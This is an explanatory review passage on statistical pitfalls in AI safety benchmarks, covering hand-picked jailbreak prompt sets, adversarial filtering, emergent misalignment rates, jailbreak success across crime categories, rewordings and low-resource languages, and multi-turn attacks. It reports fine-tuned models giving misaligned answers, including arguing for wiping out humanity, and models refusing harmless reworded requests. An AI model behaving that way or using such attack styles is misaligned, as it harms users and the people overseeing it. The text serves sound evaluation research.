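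The 81.8% is still a poor estimate of how often these models fail on disguised requests in general. The models fail on 53.1% of a random draw from the pool and on 18.4% of HarmBench's undisguised requests. Even the 53.1% describes only this pool, which is whatever the attack methods produced. A reader who sees "81.8% on a HarmBench-based test" next to "18.4% on HarmBench" could easily think the models had become less safe.

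Choosing the most successful prompts raised the failure rate, but models failed on almost the same share of requests. The average model failed at least once on 66.9% of the 200 requests with these prompts, compared with 66.7% with randomly selected ones. The most successful prompts left out 45 of the requests altogether and covered the others more heavily, so choosing them also changed the mix of subjects. Going through the requests in turn to choose prompts avoided this and found failures on 85.4% of the requests.

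Choosing a harder split made models more difficult to tell apart in one experiment and easier in another. In the first, the most successful single-message prompts distinguished 32 pairs of models, compared with 39 for random prompts. Zhang and colleagues explain that when most prompts break most models, the differences between models shrink. In the second, which used conversations of several messages, random selection gave an average ASR of 46.0% and distinguished 31 pairs. The third selection method in the table raised the ASR to 78.1% and the number of pairs to 36.

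Zhang and colleagues also checked whether the ranking of the ten models depended on the details of the selection. Doubling the number of prompts reversed the order of one pair of models out of 45. Removing one family of development models reversed two or three pairs, and building a new set of 500 prompts with none of the original ones reversed four. The ranking was fairly stable, but each of these sets contained prompts selected for success, so the check doesn't show that random prompts or real users' requests would produce the same ranking.

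The selection might also be unfair to relatives of the development models. When Zhang and colleagues removed the Llama models from the selection, the ASR of Llama 3.1 70B fell from 93.8% to 93.6%. When they removed the Gemma model, the ASR of a larger Gemma 2 model fell from 90.2% to 88.6%. All four relatives they checked had a slightly lower ASR when their family was left out, but the differences were at most 1.6 points, which could easily be chance with 500 prompts.

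One of those four relatives, a variant of Llama 3 8B trained to resist attacks, failed on only 7.0% of the prompts. This contradicts the paper's statement that every test model failed on more than 60%, unless that statement leaves the variant out. The 7.0% result also shows that a list selected to break ordinary models can still give a low failure rate for a model with an unusual defence. The model may be more robust, or the list may just contain few prompts suited to breaking it.

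### Earlier experience with filtered tests

Researchers in language processing ran into these problems before safety benchmarks became common. By about 2020, models outscored humans on several standard tests of language understanding, which left little room to measure progress. One response was adversarial filtering, in which a program uses an existing model, the adversary, to identify easy questions and then removes them.

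Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, measured how filtering a test against one model changes the results. They applied a filter called AFLite to four datasets, using each of 18 models in turn as the adversary. AFLite repeatedly trains many simple classifiers on the adversary's internal representation of the text and removes the questions that most of them answer correctly, until few easy questions remain. The researchers then tested separately trained copies of all 18 models on each filtered set.

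Filtering made the tests harder for nearly every model, and filtering with a stronger adversary generally made them harder still. In one dataset, the task is to decide whether a sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, so guessing would get about 33% right. Most of the 18 models answered 80–90% of the full set correctly, but none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest adversary.

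The filtered tests were unfair to the model used to filter them. When Phang and colleagues tested a model on questions filtered with the same pretrained model, it usually fell several places in the ranking and never rose. The effect also appeared in tests that people had written to fool a particular model. In two rounds of the ANLI dataset, that model was RoBERTa-Large. Most of the models that Phang and colleagues tested on those rounds scored near chance, but RoBERTa-Large scored clearly below it.

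The ranking also changed with the choice of adversary, even among models unrelated to it. Part of this is probably noise, because a few questions can change the order when all the models score between 35% and 45%. But a benchmark meant to compare models is of little use if its ranking depends on which model filtered the questions.

Filtering also kept a larger share of questions on which people disagree. In two of the datasets, five people had labelled each question, and the answer chosen by at least three of them counted as correct. The stronger the adversary, the less these people had agreed on the questions that remained. Some of those questions may be truly difficult, while others are ambiguous or have the wrong label. A model can be marked wrong on an ambiguous question for giving an answer that two of the five people chose.

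*Jailbreak Distillation* found little unfairness by comparison because it combined the results of four development models instead of filtering with one, and because it looked only at relatives of those models, whereas Phang and colleagues tested copies of the adversary itself. They suggested combining several adversaries to reduce the unfairness, but pointed out that this would not remove the surplus of disputed questions.

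### Eight questions about emergent misalignment

Choosing what to test based on results can also make a new kind of failure look more common than it is. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o further on code with hidden security holes. The model then sometimes gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, and even argued for wiping out humanity. They called this emergent misalignment because narrow training had produced bad behaviour on a broad range of subjects.

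Their best-known result comes from eight questions, which they picked partly for variety and partly because the models' answers were interesting. The model gave misaligned answers to these questions about 20% of the time. On 48 pre-registered questions, which they had fixed before seeing any answers, the rate was 5.7%.

The 20% rate is good evidence that the behaviour exists if the answers were clearly harmful and unrelated to the training data, and the original model did not give similar ones. The 5.7% rate is a better estimate of how often the model misbehaves on questions that nobody selected based on its answers.

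The lower rate on the 48 questions also doesn't distinguish emergent misalignment from a general loosening of safety training, although the individual answers might. A version of GPT-4o trained to go along with harmful requests scored 5.2% on those questions, almost the same as the model trained on insecure code.

The same experiment with an open model, Qwen2.5 32B, gave rates of about 4–5% on both sets. If the eight questions were simply harder than the 48, Qwen should also have done worse on them. The selection may have found weak spots particular to GPT-4o, much as AFLite did with its adversary. One other model with a low rate isn't enough to confirm this.

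Many later studies have reused these questions. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that research on emergent misalignment often relies on about 50 questions, and sometimes fewer than ten. They argue that the evidence needed depends on the claim, so showing that a behaviour occurs requires less evidence than making a claim about its cause.

Low misalignment rates are also hard to interpret without a baseline. Gupta and colleagues trained a small Llama model on harmless but unusual material, such as unpopular tastes in art, and 5.9% of its coherent answers still counted as misaligned. That figure comes from a different model and judge, so it can't be subtracted from Betley and colleagues' 5.7%. In another test, Gupta and colleagues graded one fixed set of answers with different judges and cut-offs, and the rate ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%.

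*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger comparison that shows what the eight questions can and can't measure. The researchers trained eight open models on each of 13 datasets known to cause emergent misalignment, which produced 104 altered models. They tested each one on the original eight questions, on all 56, and on 3,202 items from existing benchmarks. The benchmark items cover eight behaviours, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear).

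For the larger set, Domingues and colleagues measured how much the training had changed each behaviour:

Δ = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before).

Δ is 0 if the rate does not change and 1 if the model now always shows the behaviour. If the rate rises from 20% to 60%, Δ is 0.4 / 0.8, or 0.5.

Across the 104 altered models, the rate on the eight questions correlated at 0.84 with the average change on the larger set. For all 56 questions, the correlation was 0.90. So the original eight questions, although selected on the outcome, indicate quite well which altered models changed most overall.

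The eight questions are worse at showing what has changed. On average, the models trained on insecure code scored 0.00 on them, yet their Δ for discrimination was 0.18. The models trained on one set of wrong mathematics answers also scored 0.00, but their Δ for deception was 0.31. Among the pairs of altered models with identical rates on the eight questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour.

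A high rate on the selected questions is therefore a reasonable sign of a large change, but a rate of zero doesn't show that the training was harmless. Domingues and colleagues did not test the unaltered models on the eight questions, so this compares a rate after training with a change caused by training. They also trained each combination of model and dataset only once, and a second run could give somewhat different numbers.

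### How to read an audit of failures

Researchers sometimes check a benchmark by examining only the items that models fail, and the results are easy to misread. A well-known example involves SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. A model proposes a change to the code, and automated tests check whether the change solves the problem.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of these problems (27.6% of the set), the ones that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). In 49, the tests required details that a correct solution need not have, such as a function name that the description never mentions. In another 26, the tests checked for features that the description didn't include.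 The remaining seven had other faults.

The audit found flaws in 82 of the 138 SWE-bench Verified problems it covered, or 59.4%. The other 362 problems were not audited, so the audit establishes only that at least 16.4% of the full 500 are flawed. If 5% of the unaudited problems also have flaws, the total is about 100, or 20%.

Flaws are probably much more common among the 138 problems than in the rest, because the engineers chose which problems to examine based on failures, and tests that reject correct solutions caused some of those failures. If the engineers had instead drawn 138 problems at random and found flaws in 20%, the 95% interval for the whole set would have been about 14% to 26%.

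OpenAI had a good reason to audit problems that models had failed. The best score on the benchmark had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and the company wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to limits of the models or flaws in the benchmark. The audit showed that flaws in the benchmark may explain a large share of them. If the 82 flawed problems were impossible to solve, no model could score above 83.6%.

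That limit isn't strict, because GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. OpenAI takes this as a sign that the model had seen material about them in training. For one problem, the tests required a detail that the problem description didn't mention, and the model's reasoning included that detail from the software's later release notes.

An audit of failures can find only results that were wrongly marked as failures. Some tests may also be too lax and accept wrong solutions, but the problems they belong to would look easy and never enter the audit. In safety tests, if a developer rereads only the responses that the judge marked as harmful, every correction lowers the ASR, and the harmful responses that the judge missed are never found. An audit meant to correct the score also has to include a random sample of the responses that the judge did not mark as harmful.

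### When a hard subset is useful

Despite these problems, testers have good reason to select difficult targets, because they can then detect differences between models with fewer targets. Suppose one model fails on 1% of the target distribution and another on 2%, and all the failures fall within the most difficult 5% of targets. With a random sample, a tester needs about 2,300 targets per model for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. Within the most difficult 5%, the failure rates are 20% and 40%, and about 80 targets per model are enough.

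Testing on a hard subset also finds failures with fewer tests. In this example, 100 random targets would produce one failure from the better model on average, while 100 difficult ones would produce 20. Developers who want to repair a model need examples of what goes wrong, and those examples don't have to be representative. OODSelect also uses selection to find failures, by searching a dataset for examples on which otherwise better models do worse.

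However, people rarely treat the result as just a collection of examples. They quote the failure rate as if it described the model in general, or use the subset to rank models without checking which models' failures were used to choose it. The example above also assumes that the tester already knows which 5% is difficult. In practice, someone has to find it by running models, so luck again affects which targets are chosen, the comparison is unfair to the models used to choose them, and badly written or disputed targets are overrepresented.

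The remedy is to confirm the result on data not used in the selection. The choice of data depends on the suspected error. Rerunning the same model on the same targets shows how much of the difficulty was due to luck. Testing models not used in the selection, as Zhang and colleagues did with their prompts, shows whether the targets are also difficult for other models. Phang and colleagues recommend testing a wide range of models and not using the adversary to judge how hard a filtered test is.

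To estimate how common a failure is, the tester needs new targets, chosen by a rule that does not refer to the results. "Requests that broke model X" does not work as a rule, because finding more of them requires running model X again. If most of those requests are in Zulu, the tester can use the rule "harmful requests in Zulu" and test a new sample of them to see whether the model is really weak there. A two-stage test, which uses the first results to decide where to run the remaining tests, must also measure a suspected weakness on different data from the data that suggested it.

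A developer tuning a defence has to avoid seeing the fresh targets until all changes are finished. Dherin and colleagues set aside a final test set for this reason. Each time a developer adjusts the defence after seeing the final score, the final set becomes a little more like the tuning set, and its score becomes slightly inflated.

It would also help if the makers of a hard benchmark published the failure rate on a random draw from the same pool, as Zhang and colleagues did. Readers could then see how much of the score comes from the selection. This takes little extra work, since the pool already exists. Later users could also notice when a new model does well on the selected prompts but no better than older models on the rest.

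## How far failure rates differ between harms, wordings and languages

The choice of targets matters only to the extent that failure rates differ between them, so the gap between the highest and lowest regime rates is worth reporting alongside the average.

### Four kinds of crime

*LJ-Bench* (Tseng, Li and colleagues, 2026) contains 630 questions about 76 types of crime, based mainly on Californian law and the Model Penal Code, a model statute many US states have drawn on. It groups the types into crimes against people, property, society and animals. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model, graded each answer from 1 (a refusal or nothing useful) to 5 (detailed harmful information).

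The table shows average grades for six of the 16 model set-ups when the questions were sent without any attack. An average grade can't be read as an attack success rate (ASR), because an average of 2 could mean that a quarter of the answers got a 5 and the rest a 1, or that every answer got a 2.

| Model | People | Property | Society | Animals | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 2.2 | 2.7 | 2.2 | 1.9 | 2.3 |
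| GPT-3.5 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 1.9 | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro, loose filter | 1.5 | 2.2 | 1.5 | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| GPT-4o | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| o1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Property crimes had the highest average for 12 of the 16 set-ups and tied for the highest in another three. The largest gap between two categories was 0.9 points, for Gemini 1.0 Pro with the loose filter. Crimes against society scored higher than crimes against people for only four set-ups, and never by more than 0.1 points, so these averages give little support to the claim, stressed in the paper's abstract, that models are more vulnerable on harm to society than on harm to individuals.

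The property questions may be easier to answer innocently. One question asks which operating systems are common on powerful computers that could mine cryptocurrency. Three judge models graded the same answer to it 2, 3 and 4. Nobody has matched the categories for difficulty, as with the novice's and graduate's tests that Chouldechova and colleagues describe, so the averages can't show that property crime is a special weakness.

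The gap between categories also depends on the attack. For Gemini 1.0 Pro with the loose filter, a simple scripted attack widened the gap to 1.2 points, from 2.8 for animals to 4.0 for property. A much stronger attack, in which another model keeps revising the request, narrowed it to 0.5, with every category between 4.4 and 4.9 and property no longer the highest. Strong attacks on image classifiers also hid the differences between targets.

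A very easy test also hides differences between categories. OpenAI's o1 averaged 1.0 in all four categories without an attack. When Tseng and colleagues rewrote the questions with persuasive arguments and kept the most harmful of five answers, it averaged 2.7 on crimes against animals and between 1.7 and 1.9 on the other three.

For some models, the attack mattered much more than the category. GPT-4o's overall average ranged from 1.0 to 4.5 across ten conditions (the plain questions and nine attacks), while its four categories never differed by more than 0.5 within a condition. Comparing two categories is therefore reliable only when both are tested with the same attack.

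### How much of the gap is chance

Finer categories can reveal weaknesses that are hidden when results are averaged within four broad ones. Tseng and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 did especially badly on imprisonment and human trafficking, with an average grade of 5 under three attacks. Embezzlement was among its worst types under five attacks. They also checked five earlier benchmarks, including AdvBench and HarmBench, and found no questions on 14 of their own 76 types, including embezzlement.

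But 630 questions spread over 76 crime types is only about eight per type, and some types have only two or three. Suppose a model fails on 20% of questions in every type and each type has eight questions. By chance, about four types would show a failure rate of 50% or more, and about 13 would show no failures. The worst three types would look like particular weaknesses, even though the model fails equally often on every type. This is the winner's curse again, with crime types in place of splits. Bad scores under several attacks are somewhat better evidence that a type is a real weakness, but those attacks all use the same few questions.

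Larger categories have the same problem to a lesser degree. *TeleAI-Safety* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) sorts 342 requests into 12 categories, or about 28 per category. Three of the models it tested had an average ASR of 38% across attacks. If a model's true ASR were 38% in every category, its measured rate in each category under a single attack would have a standard deviation of about 9 points, and the highest and lowest of the 12 rates would typically differ by about 30 points by chance.

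The variance between measured category rates is roughly the true variance plus the sampling variance, so a tester can subtract the sampling variance to estimate how much the categories really differ. If the 12 measured rates have a standard deviation of 12 points and chance alone would produce one of 9, the true standard deviation is about √(12² − 9²), or 8 points.

Adding prompts makes the measured failure rate for each category more precise, unless the benchmark also adds categories. AIR-Bench 2024, which is based on government regulations and company policies, has 5,694 prompts in 314 categories, an average of 18 per category (Shaik, Li and Luo, 2026, *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*). If a model never fails in a category with 18 prompts, the 95% interval still extends to a failure rate of 18.5%.

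Chen and colleagues tested 14 models with up to 19 attacks and averaged each category's results over attacks and judges. Most of the commercial models resisted political and pornographic requests about equally well. Grok-3 and GPT-4.1 mini were weaker on cybersecurity. All the open models did relatively well on harm to minors, pornography and insults, but worse on fabricated content. Tseng and colleagues similarly found that digital crimes such as spreading malware were more often among the worst types for open models.

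Chen and colleagues may have narrowed the differences between subjects by how they chose their requests. They kept only requests that leading models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 consistently refused when asked plainly. If those models tended to answer plain requests about one subject, the filter removed those requests and left only the ones the models refused. The results are therefore better evidence of which subjects are vulnerable to attacks than of which ones models handle badly in ordinary use.

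### Five wordings of one request

Comparisons between harm categories have the drawback that the requests differ in many ways besides the subject. Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, avoided this by keeping each request's aim the same and changing only its wording. They took 370 harmful requests from HarmBench and AdvBench and prepared five versions of each:

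- the original English, which they call the canonical prompt;
- a paraphrase, made by translating the request into a distant language such as Japanese or Finnish and back;
- a Chinese translation;
- an English sentence with its noun phrases in Chinese;
- an indirect or hypothetical question, written by a language model.

Every model received the same text. Some earlier studies had the tested model translate or rephrase the requests, so their results reflected both its safety and its skill at rewording. Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged whether each answer gave practically useful harmful content. The table shows the percentage of requests that received such an answer and the average of the five rates.

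| Model | Original | Paraphrase | Chinese | Mixed | Indirect | Average | Unsafe in at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 7.6 | 7.3 | 13.5 | 7.3 | 8.4 | 8.8 | 16.8 |
| GPT-4o | 5.4 | 7.0 | 6.2 | 4.3 | 6.2 | 5.8 | 12.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.1 | 13.2 | 15.1 | 15.1 | 10.8 | 13.9 | 20.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.9 | 14.3 | 7.8 | 6.5 | 7.3 | 10.2 | 27.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 18.9 | 13.8 | 20.0 | 19.2 | 6.8 | 15.7 | 25.1 |

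No wording was the most dangerous for every model. Zhou and colleagues compared each of the four new wordings with the original for each model, and only six of the 20 differences were statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. Five of the six were decreases in unsafe responses. The only increase was for GPT-4o mini in Chinese, where responses to 24 requests became unsafe and responses to two became safe. The tests could easily have missed smaller effects, because responses to only about 26 requests changed in either direction in a typical comparison.

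The rate in the last column is higher than the rate for any single wording because different requests fail in different wordings. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave an unsafe answer to 55 requests in the original wording. Another 48 got a safe answer in the original wording but an unsafe one in at least one other version, which makes 103 out of 370, or 27.8%. If the same 55 requests had failed in every wording, the rate would be 14.9%. If failures in the five wordings had been independent of each other, it would be about 42%. The actual rate is between these two, so some requests fail in several wordings and others in only one.

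The rate for "at least one" exceeded the highest single rate by 3.3 points for GPT-4o mini and by up to 12.9 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The size of the difference is more informative than its direction, because the rate for "at least one" can never be lower than the highest single rate.

Across the five models, 5.4% to 13.0% of the 370 requests were safe in the original wording but unsafe in another. That is about 6% to 15% of the requests that were safe in the original wording.

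### Checking that the wording caused the change

Asking a model five times gives it five chances to fail, even if the wording has no effect. To check for this, Zhou and colleagues sent the original wording of every request five times to GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-V3, at the setting that makes responses least random. The responses still varied, and 98% of DeepSeek-V3's repeated answers differed in wording. But the judge's verdict did not change from safe to unsafe on any of the 370 requests, so the upper 95% limit on the rate of such changes is 1.0%. The two models' new failures (9.2% and 6.2% of requests) are therefore almost entirely due to the changed wording.

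The check did not include Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had the largest difference, so random variation could explain part of its result. The check also can't rule out that the judge makes different errors on different wordings. A human labelled 185 answers without seeing the judge's verdicts, and the two agreed closely on which answers were unsafe in all three language conditions. Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was 0.92 for English, 0.82 for Chinese and 0.81 for the mixture.

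Rewording can also change what a request asks for. The judge rated 92% to 94% of the paraphrases, translations and mixed versions as keeping the harmful aim, but only 82.4% of the indirect questions. The low failure rates for indirect questions are therefore partly due to requests that had become harmless. When Zhou and colleagues counted only the versions that kept their aim, Gemini 2.5 Pro's "at least one" rate fell only from 27.8% to 25.9%, and the other two reported results did not change.

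### Any wording or the average wording

The paper's title says that single standard prompts underestimate how sensitive safety is to wording, and its text calls the original wording an optimistic estimator. Whether the original wording is optimistic depends on which failure rate matters. If the concern is a person who will keep rewording a request, the relevant rate is the share of requests that fail in at least one version, and the original wording gives a figure that is far too low. If the question is how often a request fails when people word it in various ways, the average over wordings is more relevant. The original wording overestimated that average for three of the five models. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, it gave 14.9%, against an average of 10.2%.

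The same test result therefore overstates robustness for one purpose and understates it for another. The average in the table also weights the five versions equally, although few people are likely to write English sentences with Chinese nouns.

Zhou and colleagues suggest using roughly three wordings. They calculated that, on average, one randomly chosen wording found 53% of the requests that failed in at least one of the five, two found 73% and three found 85%. These percentages apply only to this set of five, three of which relied on the same Chinese translation software. All five together reach 100% by definition, and a sixth wording of a different kind could find more failures.

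Ordinary rewording also made models refuse harmless requests. Zhou and colleagues applied the same five versions to 250 harmless prompts from XSTest, a benchmark of requests that only sound dangerous. Depending on the model, between 6% and 18% of the prompts were answered in the original wording but refused in another. DeepSeek-V3 had a rate of 18.0%, about three times its 6.2% rate of new unsafe answers. The two prompt sets cover different subjects, so these percentages are not strictly comparable, but rewording can evidently cause both unsafe answers and refusals of harmless requests.

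These modest average effects apply to rewordings that nobody chose for their success, but an attacker can pick a style that works on a particular model. In Chen and colleagues' tests, rewriting a request as a question about the past succeeded on 87% of requests against Gemini 2.5 Pro, but on only 25% against GPT-5 and 24% against Claude 3.5. The fictional settings that Golchin and Wetter used had a similarly large effect. A benchmark that samples a few neutral paraphrases would reveal little of either effect.

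### Languages

The Chinese results also show how the definition of failure can reverse a comparison between languages. Gemini 2.5 Pro refused 71.4% of the requests in English and 58.6% in Chinese. If every answer without a refusal counts as a failure, its failure rate was higher in Chinese (41.4%) than in English (28.6%). But the share of answers with useful harmful content was lower in Chinese (7.8%) than in English (14.9%). About a third of the Chinese answers neither refused nor gave such content. Zhou and colleagues cut off every answer at 256 tokens (word fragments), which may have removed harmful details from some of the longer ones.

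Chinese also has a great deal of training text, so results in Chinese may not generalize to languages with less. Tseng and colleagues translated their crime questions into Bengali, Swahili and Javanese and kept the most harmful of the three answers.

| Model | English, average grade | Most harmful of three languages |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.0 Pro, loose filter | 1.7 | 3.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, no filter | 1.0 | 2.6 |
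| GPT-4o mini | 1.1 | 1.7 |
| GPT-4o | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| o1 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| GPT-3.5 | 2.0 | 1.6 |

The translated questions had three tries and the English ones only one, so part of each increase may come from the extra tries. Even so, the change for the two Gemini models is many times larger than for GPT-4o or o1. GPT-3.5's result decreased despite the extra tries, perhaps because it wrote worse answers in these languages. The grade measures how useful an answer is to a criminal, so a low grade can result from poor Swahili as well as from safety training.

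Chen and colleagues also found that an attack using less common languages worked much better on some models than on others. Its attack success rate (ASR) was 4% for o1, 13% for GPT-4.1, 18% for Claude 3.5 and 46% for Grok-3. Claude 3.5's rate was above its 11% average over 15 attacks, while GPT-4.1's was far below its average of 36%. A developer therefore can't test one model in several languages and use the results to correct another model's ASR.

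### Longer conversations

The evidence on conversation length is harder to interpret, because long and short tests usually differ in other ways. Chen and colleagues tested their own attack, Morpheus, which runs over several messages and adjusts to the model's replies. It had the highest success rate of the 15 attacks on seven of the nine commercial models. It succeeded on 40% of requests against Claude 3.5, where the next best attack reached 27%, and on 88% against GPT-4.1.

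Morpheus sends more messages than a single-prompt attack, learns from each reply and has more opportunities to succeed. Any of these differences could explain the result. It was not the strongest attack on every model. On GPT-5 it reached 51%, compared with 61% for an attack that puts the request into code.

Length alone does not seem to guarantee a higher failure rate. In *Jailbreak Distillation*, randomly chosen multi-message attacks succeeded somewhat less often than randomly chosen single-message ones. The two pools came from different attack methods, so this comparison, like the first, doesn't isolate the effect of length.

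In a cleaner experiment, the tester would send the same request to the same model both as a single message and as a series of messages written in advance, with the same number of tries for each. The tester could then add a separate condition in which the messages adapt to the model's replies.

### Whether one safety trait explains the pattern

If models differed only in a single trait, "safety", the choice of regime would matter less. A model with more of the trait would do better in every category and language, and any reasonable split would rank the models correctly. Statisticians who study exams have a simple model of this kind, the Rasch model, which gives each test-taker one level of ability and each question one level of difficulty:

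*p* = σ(θ − *z*) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − *z*)).

Here *p* is the chance of a correct response, θ is the language model's ability and *z* is the prompt's difficulty. When θ equals *z*, the chance is 50%. A model with θ = 2 has an 88% chance on a prompt with *z* = 0 and a 27% chance on one with *z* = 3.

The method could be very useful for correcting selected splits. If the Rasch model holds and the tester knows the difficulty of each prompt, they can fairly compare two AI models tested on different prompts by adjusting each score for the difficulty of the prompts.

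AIMS's *XSTest*, a page from a Stanford laboratory, reports such an analysis of 36,450 responses, one from each of 81 models to each of the 450 XSTest prompts. XSTest contains the 250 harmless prompts mentioned above and 200 similar ones that are unsafe. A correct response answers a harmless prompt or refuses an unsafe one. The researchers fitted the Rasch model to 80% of the responses and used it to predict the other 20%.

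The predictions had an AUC of 0.924 on the responses used for fitting and 0.899 on the others. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct response received a higher predicted chance of being correct than a randomly chosen incorrect one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ordering gives 1. One ability score per model and one difficulty score per prompt are therefore enough to predict most of the pattern in these data.

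A high AUC doesn't prove that models differ in a single trait, or even that they differ at all. Suppose all models are identical, with a 98% chance of passing on nine-tenths of the prompts and a 30% chance on the rest. Predicting results from prompt difficulty alone would then give an AUC of about 0.88. The AUC of 0.899 would show that a single trait explains the differences between models only if it were well above what prompt difficulty alone gives and a version with two traits did no better.

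XSTest's mix of unsafe and harmless prompts is a reason to expect that it measures two traits. A model that refused every prompt would get the 200 unsafe ones right and score 44%, while a model that answered every prompt would get the 250 harmless ones right and score 56%. With complete data, the Rasch model estimates a model's ability only from its number of correct responses, so these two would receive fairly similar abilities although they disagree on every prompt. A tester who wants to know about harmful answers should fit the Rasch model to the 200 unsafe prompts separately.

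The test on held-out responses is also fairly lenient. The researchers held back individual responses, not whole models or prompts, so each prediction concerned a model and a prompt that both appeared elsewhere in the data. The test therefore measures how well the method fills in missing results for those models and prompts, not how well it predicts behaviour on a new language or kind of harm. AIMS also marks XSTest as saturated, meaning it no longer separates the best models well.

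In the Rasch model, a higher θ means a better chance of a safe answer on every prompt, so it can't describe two models whose order changes between regimes. Zhou and colleagues' results show such a change between English and Chinese. In the original English, GPT-4o mini gave unsafe answers to 7.6% of the requests and Gemini 2.5 Pro to 14.9%. In Chinese, the rates were 13.5% for GPT-4o mini and 7.8% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Both gaps are at least 2.5 times their standard errors, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

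Changes in ranking between whole benchmarks are weaker evidence. Shaik and colleagues tested 26 small models, with up to 4 billion parameters, on five benchmarks, and the rankings varied. Gemma 2 2B did well on HarmBench, AIR-Bench and a test of social bias, while Llama 3.2 led on a set of 100 short, obviously unsafe prompts.

But the benchmarks also scored answers differently, and many of the small models' answers were neither harmful nor refusals. One model scored close to zero on the multiple-choice bias test because it often wrote words such as "Okay" instead of choosing a letter. Its low score reflects a failure to follow the format, so the resulting change in rank isn't evidence of a second safety trait. Zhou and colleagues' reversal is more convincing because the requests, judge and scoring rule stayed the same across languages.

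## When an average over many regimes hides a failure

Because failure rates differ so much between regimes, a tester has good reason to cover many of them. But if the tester reports only an average, a model can fail almost completely in one regime and still get a good score.

### Who chooses the target

Suppose a tester measures the failure rate in each of *G* regimes. Let αⱼ be the rate in regime *j* and *w*ⱼ the share of real requests that fall in it. The tester can combine the rates in several ways, and each assumes something different about who chooses the target.

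| Rate | Formula | Who chooses the target |
|---|---|---|
| Average | (1/*G*) Σ αⱼ | The tester, who gives every regime the same weight |
| Usage-weighted | Σ *w*ⱼαⱼ | Ordinary users, who don't look for the model's weaknesses |
| Worst-regime | max αⱼ | An attacker who knows the weakest regime and can reach it |

The average depends on how the tester divides targets into categories. Splitting fraud into three categories triples its weight relative to each of the others, even though neither the model nor its users have changed.

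The worst-regime rate is the highest value any set of weights could produce, because a weighted average can't exceed the largest rate in it. Usually only some users are attackers, so the actual failure rate lies between the usage-weighted and worst-regime rates. In the earlier example with four regimes, these were 3.2% and 45%. If attackers sent a tenth of all harmful requests and always used the weakest regime, the overall rate would be 0.9 × 3.2 + 0.1 × 45, or about 7.4%.

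That upper limit holds only for mixtures of the tested regimes. *On the Limitations of General Purpose Domain Generalisation Methods* (2022) describes theoretical work that assumes an adversary picks each new domain but has to build it by mixing domains from a fixed list.

### A colour cue that reverses

Colored MNIST is a simple test that shows how an average can mislead. The classifier has to decide whether a handwritten digit from MNIST is low (0 to 4) or high (5 to 9). A random quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong, so a classifier that relies on the digit's shape can be right at most 75% of the time. The digits are also coloured. The colour matches the label in 90% of the pictures in one domain, 80% in another, and only 10% in a third, where it usually points to the wrong answer.

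Salaudeen and Koyejo (2022), in *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations*, trained classifiers on two domains and tested them on the third, for all three combinations. The table shows the accuracy of three training methods. ARM lets a classifier adapt to new data, and TCRI, their own method, is designed to ignore cues that change between domains.

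| Training method | Colour right 90% of the time | Colour right 80% | Colour right 10% | Average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 71.8% | 72.8% | 10.0% | 51.5% | 10.0% |
| ARM | 81.9% | 74.5% | 10.2% | 55.6% | 10.2% |
| TCRI | 54.7% | 60.1% | 53.0% | 55.9% | 53.0% |

Each row describes three classifiers, because the training data changed with the test domain. The classifier tested on the reversed domain was trained on the other two domains, where colour was right 85% of the time and shape at most 75%. It evidently relied on colour, since colour alone would give exactly 10% accuracy in the reversed domain. The other two classifiers were trained partly on the reversed domain, so colour was right only about half the time in their training data and they had to use shape.

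A single classifier that used only colour would score 90%, 80% and 10%. Its average of 60% would be higher than any in the table. Testing it on more domains could make it look even better. With nine domains where colour is right 90% of the time and one where it is right 10% of the time, the average is 82%. Increasing the nine to 99 raises the average to 89.2%.

Salaudeen and Koyejo also added a fourth domain. When colour was right 70% of the time in the new domain, standard training averaged 59.3% accuracy over the four domains, with 16.3% in the reversed domain. When colour was right only 20% of the time, the average was almost the same, at 60.6%, but the worst accuracy in any domain was 52.6%. The two averages don't show this difference, which is partly a real improvement in the classifiers because the new domain was also added to the training data.

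ARM and TCRI also have nearly equal averages, although their worst accuracies differ by more than 40 points. ARM's 81.9% is above the 75% limit for shape, so it must have used colour too. But TCRI's 53.0% is barely above the 50% that tossing a coin would score in every domain, and a coin would also beat standard training on the worst domain. A system that is equally useless everywhere can therefore get the better worst-regime score, and a reader needs the average as well to notice this. Salaudeen and Koyejo acknowledge that their method, TCRI, is very conservative and gives up useful cues when the new domains resemble the old ones.

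The score also depended on how the researchers chose among trained versions of a classifier. IRM, a method for finding cues that work equally well in all the training domains, scored 10.0% on the reversed domain when they chose the version by its accuracy on familiar data, and 51.0% when they chose it using some data from the reversed domain. Developers rarely have such data in advance.

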